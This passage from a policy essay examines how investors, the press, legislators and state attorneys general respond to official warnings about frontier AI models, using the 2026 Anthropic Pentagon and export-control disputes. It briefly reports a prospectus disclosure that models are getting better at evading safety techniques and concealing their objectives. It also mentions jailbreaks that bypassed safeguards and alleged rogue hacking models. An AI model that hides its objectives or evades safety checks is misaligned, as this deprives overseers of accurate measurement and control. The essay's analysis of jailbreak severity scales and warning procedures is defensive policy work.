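Investors put pressure on Anthropic because they wanted to avoid a ban that would reach all Pentagon contractors, not because they wanted safer models. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes some as frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials. Others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired the company's position.

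In *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) found a similar split among six investors. One flatly disagreed with the company, while another expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for it. The company had about 270 other investors, but the largest mattered most, and Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that they were publicly quiet.

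Some investors instead called contacts in the administration, and a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon to express concern. An agency that issues a warning should expect similar pressure, because investors may find it easier to get officials to withdraw a warning than to get the developer to fix its model.

Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked memo about the dispute, which may have helped with the investors' complaint about diplomacy. But Anthropic did not change its position on the contract terms.

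The cycle that Rao feared did not develop. The company's value and revenue both rose quickly:

| 2026 | Valuation | Annual rate of revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, before the designation | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May, during the court case | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November, at the offering | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

The May revenue figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of a $65 billion funding round (Anthropic, 2026), and the November figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The dispute did not stop Anthropic from raising money. But investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in May than in February, and they might have paid more without the dispute. They might equally have paid less because they expected growth to slow as the company got bigger. Judge Lin had also blocked most of the government's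 measures on March 26, so Rao's prediction was never fully tested.

### What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. The risk factors section, where companies must list what could go wrong for investors, takes up 69,800 words, or about 30% of the document (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

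Anthropic said it might suffer "material revenue losses" from Trump's February order and the Pentagon's designation, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that officials could again take actions like the June export controls, and that such actions could damage its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors whatever the outcome.

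Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic nevertheless said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

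Some of the disclosures resemble what a testing agency might put in a warning. Nolan reports that Anthropic described its models as getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". Three weeks later, investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had first proposed. Most of them had probably heard Anthropic discuss these dangers before, so the price does not show how they would react to a new and specific finding from CAISI.

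### Why disclosure can protect a company without changing its model

If a prospectus for a US share offering contains an important false statement or omits an important fact the law requires, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A specific risk factor makes such a case much harder to win, because buyers can't easily argue that the company hid a danger it described. In 1995, Congress gave companies further protection for forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings. That protection excludes initial offerings, but it can cover what Anthropic tells investors from now on.

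A developer can use disclosure to shift blame. If CAISI warned a developer that users could easily bypass its safeguards, the developer could add a paragraph about the risk to its next filing and leave the safeguards unchanged. Investors could then decide whether to accept the risk, but people whom an attacker might harm would be no safer.

A risk factor protects a company less if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused some. In 2023, a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit over this proceed. A developer might face the same argument if it wrote that its safeguards "may fail" when it had a private official report that they had failed. It could avoid this by describing the risk more accurately, though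 that may be impossible if the report is classified.

Being candid also carries some legal risk. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Someone harmed by a model could cite those statements as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

Shareholder lawsuits may give directors more reason to act on an official warning. Delaware courts can hold directors personally liable for consciously ignoring signs of serious danger. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders pursue Boeing's directors over their response to the first fatal crash of a 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A written warning to an AI developer's board could similarly be used as evidence that its directors knew of a danger. However, insurers paid the Boeing settlement, and these cases are hard to win and usually come after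 the harm.

### Whether the offering hurried Anthropic in June

After Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5, Semafor suggested that the company's upcoming share offering was adding to the pressure on it, since shares are hard to sell while a key product is off the market. The timing fits, as Anthropic (2026) had announced on June 1, 11 days before the Commerce Department imposed the controls, that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. Senior staff were in Washington within two days of the shutdown.

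The reports establish the filing, the trip and the settlement. That the offering caused the company to settle quickly is an inference, and there are several reasons to be cautious about it:

- Lost sales were enough of a reason to hurry. At the $37.5 million a day in the earlier example, 18 days would cost $675 million.
- Anthropic had set neither a price nor a size for the offering, and the shares did not start trading until November. It could probably have absorbed a few weeks' delay.
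- The draft was already with regulators when Anthropic declined to withdraw the model on June 12.
- The government helped set the pace, because CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes.

Anthropic kept fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, even in the weeks before it published the prospectus. The offering may well have made the company more eager to get Fable 5 back, but it did not make Anthropic settle every dispute with the government.

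### The share price since the offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The price has changed a lot since then, mostly for reasons that have little to do with official warnings. One way to judge a piece of news is to compare the company's shares with the market or with similar companies on the same day:

| Date | Anthropic | Comparison | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 24 | Down 9% in early trading, to below $83 | Cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius down 8% | Fall in AI shares |
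| November 30 | Up 15.9% | Nasdaq Composite index up 1.5% | Rumors about encryption; Amodei's plan for federal oversight |
| December 3 | Up 8.3%, to a record close | US indexes mixed | Officials' comments on AI and cryptography |

The three figures for November 24 in Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026) suggest that nearly all of the fall in Anthropic's shares that day was common to AI companies generally. On November 30, by contrast, the shares beat the index by more than 14 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

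Two articles explain the November 30 rise in Anthropic's shares differently. *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등* (김, 2026), from the South Korean outlet Newsway, credited the company's plans to put safety first and adjust the pace of development. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) put more weight on rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in encryption. The rumors seem the better explanation, because the shares had already risen 11% the previous Friday, before Amodei's plan was in the news. But both stories were circulating on Monday, and the price alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

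Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% to a record close on December 3, the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). US agencies were discussing recent AI advances in cryptography at the time, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Investors may have been relieved, or they may have taken the agencies' attention as a sign of how capable the company's models were.

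An official warning can raise a developer's share price by convincing investors that the developer is ahead of its rivals. Suppose a warning that a model is very good at breaking into networks makes investors expect a 10% chance of an order costing the developer $5 billion, which is an expected loss of $500 million. If the developer is valued at $1.5 trillion and the same warning convinces investors that its lead makes it worth 1% more, it gains $15 billion. A warning that safeguards are weak, with no praise for the model's abilities, would give investors less reason to bid up the shares.

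### What would show that investors changed a release

The clearest evidence that investors act on official warnings would be a funding agreement that withheld money until the developer fixed its safeguards. Investors have set similar conditions for other purposes. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. Amazon's funding for Anthropic also includes installments that depend on milestones, according to Augment.

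An investor could make a $5 billion installment depend on a new CAISI test. A developer that refused could look for the money elsewhere, so it would not lose the whole $5 billion. If replacing the money cost an extra 10%, the developer would lose $500 million, slightly more than the profit lost in a four-week delay.

Board minutes could also show that directors postponed a launch after investors raised a warning, provided an earlier plan recorded the original date. A fall in the share price would be much weaker evidence, since managers might respond only with a reassuring statement, or might weaken a safeguard that was slowing sales. In an interview published in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

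## The press and legislators

News organizations matter because they can bring a warning to people who control something a developer needs. Investors, customers and insurers often learn of a warning from the news. News organizations seldom have such control themselves, since they don't host a developer's models or provide much of its revenue.

In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, several resigned, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts this dispute and also describes an activist who went on hunger strike for 30 days in 2025 to demand that Anthropic pause its work toward artificial general intelligence. Journalists covered the strike, but nobody reported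 any dialogue with the company. The Maven stories reached skilled staff whose departure would have hurt Google, while the hunger strike probably reached few people with similar influence over Anthropic.

Embarrassing press coverage can be enough to make a company change a product when the fix is easy. Google improved its AI search summaries in 2024 after one suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. After the Guardian revealed that contractors had been listening to users' Siri recordings, Apple began asking users' permission before reviewing them.

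### A model of the press as a regulator

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, use these two cases to introduce a model of whether bad publicity could make companies build safe AI without any help from government. The model has two groups of players. Creators decide whether to make a safe product or an unsafe one, and users decide whether to adopt it. Each round pairs one creator with one user. With typical values from the paper, the payoffs are:

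| | User adopts | User refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe product | User gains 0.4, creator gains 0.3 | User gets 0, creator loses 0.1 |
| Unsafe product | User loses 0.8, creator gains 0.4 | Both get 0 |

The creator gains 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product, but making the product safe reduces its payoff by 0.1. Users cannot tell whether the product is safe. They can always adopt it, always refuse it, or follow either a good or a bad news outlet. The good outlet investigates and identifies the product correctly 90% of the time, but following it reduces a user's payoff by 0.1. The bad outlet guesses at random, and following it has no such penalty. Over time, players copy strategies with higher payoffs.

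The payoffs imply a simple condition for safety to be worth its cost. A safe creator wins over a reader of the good outlet with probability q, the outlet's accuracy, and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Making a safe product therefore pays when

x × (2q − 1) × b > c

where x is the share of users who follow the good outlet, b is the creator's gain from an adoption and c is the cost of safety. With the values above, x has to be more than 31%. If the outlet is right only 70% of the time, x has to be about 63%. At an accuracy of 62.5% or less, safety does not pay even if everybody reads the outlet.

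Users also have to find the news worth paying for. They do better to refuse AI if fewer than about 41% of creators are safe, and to adopt everything and ignore the news if more than about 82% are. This produces a cycle in which careful readers make safety profitable, users then stop reading, and unsafe creators exploit them until the news becomes valuable again.

In a model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, publicity fails when the information is too unreliable, or when the news or safety costs too much. With the other values fixed, cooperation broke down once the news cost users more than about 0.35 or safety cost creators more than about 0.25. Of the about 1.2 million starting mixes of strategies the researchers tried, 38.6% ended with every creator making unsafe products and every user refusing them. Players could escape that state in a second version of the model, where they occasionally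 try a strategy at random.

Secrecy about test results makes both conditions on information harder to meet. When CAISI publishes nothing, journalists have to rely on leaks, which take more work to obtain and are more often wrong than published results.

The model leaves out several things that matter for official warnings, including agencies, launch dates and any way for users to switch to a rival. Its news outlets make random mistakes, but real outlets may be biased for or against AI, and readers usually hear from several at once. The researchers suggest bias and multiple sources as topics for later work.

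They also acknowledge that the model covers only harm to the product's user. If strangers suffered the harm instead, as in most cyberattacks, users would always do best by adopting the product. Nobody would then pay for the news, and creators would have no reason to pay for safety.

Finally, a creator in the model can never gain from bad publicity. Anthropic did gain from it in early 2026.

### The public response to the Pentagon dispute

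On February 28, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic, Claude reached first place in Apple's US app rankings. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described social media users urging others to drop ChatGPT because OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

The market research firm Sensor Tower measured the reaction, as Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday. Nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, and the app's one-star reviews increased by 775%. On Monday, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

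The dispute did not cause all of Claude's rise. The app ranked 124th on January 28, and 9to5Mac credits a Super Bowl advertising campaign with taking it into the top 10 on February 13, two weeks before the designation. In EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the app had stayed in the top 10 nearly every day since then. Sensor Tower's figures don't quite fit that account, because they show Claude jumping more than 20 places in the last week of February. If Sensor Tower is right, the dispute explains more of the rise than the spokesperson's account suggests.

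App rankings also exaggerate the damage to OpenAI, because they reflect recent downloads rather than total users. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% that Saturday but were soon only 2% below the previous week's level.

OpenAI responded within days. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. By Tuesday, OpenAI was renegotiating to explicitly prohibit the use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Public anger at the company that officials had favored therefore changed a contract,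 but it did not change a model.

An agency cannot assume that publicity will hurt the developer it names. If official criticism brings in customers, the public's term in the inequality becomes negative, and the developer would lose those customers by giving in to the critics. But many users sided with Anthropic because the government was punishing it for keeping restrictions on its model. They would have had much less reason to support a company whose safeguards had failed a test.

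### What Congress can do before a release

Members of Congress can act on a warning in several ways, but only a new law can stop a company from releasing a model.

| Tool | Time it takes | Who can use it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Days | Any member | Publicity and perhaps a reply |
| Briefing | Weeks | Mainly committees | Information, often in private |
| Hearing | Weeks | A committee, led by its chair | Public testimony |
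| Subpoena | Weeks, or many months if the company resists | Usually the chair or a committee majority | Documents or forced testimony |
| Law or budget | Usually a year or more | Majorities in both chambers, and normally the president | Binding duties, or money for testing |

The minority party can do little beyond writing letters. On June 8, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its Republican chair for a hearing with administration officials, including Bessent and Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing* (2026)). The committee had already planned a hearing for June 11. The witness list in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) included people from a technology trade association, two think tanks and a research institute, but nobody from a testing agency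 or a developer.

The threat of a law also puts little pressure on a company to change any one release. The law would bind every developer, so a company would do little to prevent it by fixing its own model. Rivals would bear the same costs, so the company has less to fear from the law than from losing a customer to one of them.

### The letter about Gemma

The best example of a letter changing a model's availability concerns Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. On October 31, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. She had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about similar fabrications. Hours after the letter, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models,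 according to Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*.

The timing makes it very likely that the letter prompted the removal, though Google was vague about its reasons at first. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface and that the company said the model was not meant for consumers' factual questions.

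Blackburn was not satisfied and sent Google a second letter, which her office summarized in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She pointed out that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main commercial model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent the problem. She told the company to shut its models down until it could control them.

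By the checks used for other cases, access to Gemma narrowed slightly and its behavior did not change. Google gave up very little, because Gemma is free and AI Studio was only one way to use it. Senator Blackburn's letter was enough to get this small concession, but a similar letter might well achieve nothing against a model that brings in $260 million a week. Blackburn could also demonstrate the fault herself by typing a question, which a legislator usually can't do with a warning about cyberattacks.

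### How warnings about Mythos reached Congress and the president

Anthropic gave the first public warning about Mythos in April 2026, when it announced that it was holding the model back. Three days later, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. White House officials met Amodei on April 17.

Bessent became the most important person relaying the warning inside the administration, although he did not oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns about the financial sector, and that one source thought banks and infrastructure companies trusted him. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, May 2026) describes him as privately alarmed at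 the slow pace of policy and frustrated with a top White House cyber official.

Congress learned about Mythos largely from AI companies. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' cyber abilities (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)). In May, Anthropic's executives gave members a live demonstration, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The committee's Democrats wanted a classified briefing too. An aide who attended the demonstration told CyberScoop that it had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models, so that the agencies could fix flaws before attackers found them. A developer that shows Congress its own model's dangers can evidently strengthen the case for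 using the model more widely.

The warnings led to executive action, but it was slow and weaker than some had expected. On May 21, Trump postponed signing an order because he thought it might hinder America's lead over China (Fortune (2026)). He signed Executive Order 14409, which contains a voluntary testing framework, on June 2. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Mythos had seemed likely to dramatically change the administration's approach. Published accounts credit the order far more to Bessent and the banks than to anyone in Congress.

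Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted mandatory testing. On the day of President Trump's AI order, Warner's office (2026) published a list of questions for the Treasury, including whether it had access to frontier models for testing. At a hearing the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Warner that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" (FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout*).

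At the Banking Committee's hearing on June 11, Warner claimed that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, so a senator can disclose a secret finding even if disclosing it might end an official's career.

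An anonymous US official confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, during a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. But the official added that this did not mean Mythos had been able to exploit them in that time, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The NSA declined to comment.

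Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that he should have added caveats, and that the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools in particular conditions. By then, social media users had misreported an internal test as a confirmed breach of the NSA, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains. It is well established that a test took place and found flaws quickly. The findings are secret, so it is unknown how far Mythos got or how much help it had.

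Warner's remark had no visible effect on a release. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day, but detailed accounts of that decision trace it to Amazon's jailbreak report. The hearing also did not lead to an immediate push for compulsory testing. As their follow-up, Democrats on the committee publicized a call to advance a bill on exports of AI chips to China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026).

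Legislators learned of the controls after the administration had imposed them. Four days later, Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, had still not been briefed on the reasons, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*. On June 18, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They asked for a reply by June 26. Representative Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

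The government partly restored access to Mythos 5 on that date, but this was probably a coincidence. Lutnick said the reason was that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), and CAISI and the NSA had rejected and then tested Anthropic's changes in the intervening days. In July, after both models were available again, a Commerce official told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

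If these letters had any influence, they encouraged lifting restrictions. In an August letter, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that unpredictable controls could drive customers to Chinese models. The senators supported action against serious risks but wanted Congress to set the rules in law (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Warner's office, 2026).

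### State attorneys general

A state attorney general, unlike a member of Congress, can sue a developer and ask a judge to order changes to its product. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that broke into other companies' systems, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

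The suits rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the suits may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT. The states say the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing.

An official warning could be strong evidence in a case like this, because it can show what a developer knew and when. For example, CAISI might tell a developer in March that users can easily bypass a model's safeguards, and in April the developer might advertise the model as thoroughly tested. A jury could compare the two statements. State investigators can usually demand documents before they sue, so they might obtain even a private warning, unless the government had classified it. It isn't clear that any state has yet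 used a CAISI or AISI finding this way.

Court judgments can be large enough to affect a release. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million, for a total of $942 million. The four-week delay in the earlier example costs $420 million in profit. That delay would be worth its cost if it made a judgment as large as New Mexico's 45 percentage points less likely. If eight such judgments were at stake, reducing the chance of each by about six points would be enough.

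That calculation overstates the lawsuits' effect in some ways. A developer would pay years later, if at all, and delaying the next model does not undo harm from the last one. OpenAI is likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. A developer can also reduce its legal risk by making more modest statements about safety, without changing the model.

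The timing is a bigger problem. Most of the states that sued Meta did so in 2023, but the company did not agree to settle until August 2026, when it accepted stronger child-safety measures and a settlement of up to $18 billion. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a case like that ended. The eight suits against OpenAI came too late to have caused the company to introduce a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections in August, and all the incidents in them may date from before that change. Earlier legal pressure might have caused it, since Florida had sued in June and dozens of private cases were under way, but OpenAI could have had other reasons. In October the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

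The eight states want financial penalties and further changes to ChatGPT. Because OpenAI regularly replaces the models behind ChatGPT, an order about the product's design could apply to models that did not exist when the states sued. The states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That would restrict future models but not the ones already on sale.

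### Laws for later models

Legislation works on a similar timescale. A California senator introduced a bill on frontier AI safety in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A narrower law passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, almost two years after the first bill. At the pace Dave and colleagues measured, the median developer would have improved its best scores seven to nine times in that time.

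The California law required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so an official warning could also be used as evidence. The state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier example, the developer earns that much from a new model in about 40 minutes, so the fine alone would not delay a launch. The reporting duty may matter more, because it gives officials a record of incidents to use when the next model comes out.

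Congress could also pay for more federal testing, but CAISI would still need new legal powers to hold a model back.

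## Choosing whom to warn and what to say

An agency that can't hold a model back can still decide what change to ask for, whom to tell and when. Timing matters a lot because most audiences that could hurt a developer need weeks to act.

### A procedure for the agency

1. Say what should change. A developer can do very little with a request to be safer, and nobody could check whether it had complied. It can block requests for exploits, or sell only to vetted customers for a month.
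2. List who could impose a cost on the developer, and check that they can decide before the launch. The loss itself may come later, as long as the developer believes in it beforehand. A bank about to sign a contract is useful, but an insurer whose policy renews in eight months probably isn't.
3. Decide whether to tell only the developer, a few exposed firms as well, or everybody.
4. Set a deadline for the developer's answer, early enough for somebody else to act if the answer is no.
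5. Name the test result that would end the warning.
6. Record what the developer does, starting with the launch date and safeguards it had planned before it heard from the agency.

The agency should usually warn the developer privately before publishing. The agency may have made a mistake, and Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Private notice also keeps a working technique away from attackers. Finally, it gives the developer a stronger incentive to fix the problem, because a fix before publication can avoid all the losses a public warning would cause, whereas customers who have read a warning may stay wary even after a fix. This incentive depends on the developer expecting publication, so the first letter should give the publication date.

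The agency should tell others sooner if the developer has already refused to act, or if those others can protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off a feature. CAISI would first have to check whether its agreement with the developer allows this, and the administration might object anyway.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, usually gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A frontier model could be close to obsolete by then. If a launch is three weeks away, an agency might give the developer two days to send corrections and five more to respond, which leaves two weeks for everyone else.

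### What makes a warning usable

The warning should identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards. For instance, a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards would provide little evidence about Mythos 5, although the underlying model was the same.

Warnings that name only a product are too broad. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. Each of these names covers several models, so a customer would need to know which ones the investigators used. Because safeguards failed on all four products, the finding also gives customers no reason to switch from one to another.

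A usable warning can be short. For example:

> Model X, version 3.1, with the safeguards of May 4, wrote a working exploit in 60 of 100 tests. The best model now on sale did so in 12. Companies that use a certain remote-access program are exposed. The developer should block requests for such exploits, and should not launch on May 25 unless the model succeeds in no more than 5% of new tests.

The second sentence compares the severity with that of available models, because nobody can otherwise tell how much the launch would add to the danger. The last sentence gives the remedy and the condition for withdrawing the warning. The agency should run several hundred tests before withdrawing it, because a model that succeeds in 5 tests out of 100 could have a true success rate as high as 11%.

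Warnings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A new filter, or the launch of a rival that succeeds 60 times out of 100, would be a reason to test Model X again.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four parts:

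| | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It greatly speeds up experts' work | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | Many | A single flaw |
| Ease of use in an attack | How much effort an attacker needs once they know the technique | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
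| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

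Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale could help an agency and a developer judge a jailbreak's severity by the same criteria. A careless warning can make a jailbreak worse on this scale, since publishing the technique raises its discoverability. A public warning should describe what the model did but not how the testers got it to do so.

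However, Anthropic proposed the scale only weeks after arguing that a jailbreak of its own model was trivial. The other models it tested could produce the same exploit, so the capability gain would be about zero, and the scale would have given the government very little reason to act. That result may well be right, but Anthropic chose the comparison models. An agency should choose them itself and test them with the safeguards that an attacker would face.

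I would be more worried about the moving baseline.

If one developer releases a model that writes exploits freely, every later jailbreak with the same effect scores zero when compared with what is already available, although the attacks do just as much harm. A warning should therefore give the jailbroken model's own success rate as well as the comparison.

The scale also covers only cyberattacks, and a severity score doesn't include advice on what to do. A warning needs some information on how severe a flaw is, how likely attackers are to use it, and how to respond. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from three systems for rating software flaws that address these separately: CVSS scores severity, EPSS estimates likelihood, and SSVC helps an organization choose a response.

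### CISA's catalog of exploited flaws

Since 2021, CISA has kept a public catalog of software flaws and the dates by which federal civilian agencies must fix them. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a unique identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and there is a clear remedy. Each entry names the supplier and product, describes the flaw, and gives the required action and due date, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025).

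The catalog seems to speed up fixes, though less than one might hope. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by the security company Bitsight to measure how quickly organizations fixed flaws. Half of the listed flaws detected were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. Some of that gap is probably because listed flaws are ones that attackers are already using and that have a remedy.

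On average, organizations fixed only 40% of listed flaws by the due date. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than others to meet the deadline. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA's original directive required progress reports but didn't penalize late fixes. Requiring progress reports may therefore encourage timely fixes even without penalties.

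On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) announced a directive that sets deadlines for fixing flaws by risk. The deadline depends on whether a system is publicly exposed, whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into that group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

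*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that the most consequential detail in the directive is the point from which the deadline is counted. An AI warning should likewise say whether the developer's deadline is counted from the private letter or from publication.

A warning issued before a launch could not meet CISA's second condition, because nobody has attacked anything with the model yet. An AI catalog could instead require a second tester to reproduce the result. The remedy differs more, because CISA mostly tells users to install the supplier's update, and customers can't repair a developer's AI model. An AI catalog would need one action for the developer and another for customers, such as keeping the model away from passwords until it passes a new test.

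### A warning three weeks before launch

Suppose an agency issues the warning about Model X on May 4 and the developer needs seven weeks to fix and retest it. The developer can launch on May 25 and sell the model with the flaw for four weeks, or wait for the fix. Waiting costs $420 million in profit, as in the earlier example, which uses the quarterly revenue of $17 billion from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

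The added probabilities below are invented. Each is the Δp of the earlier inequality, in percentage points.

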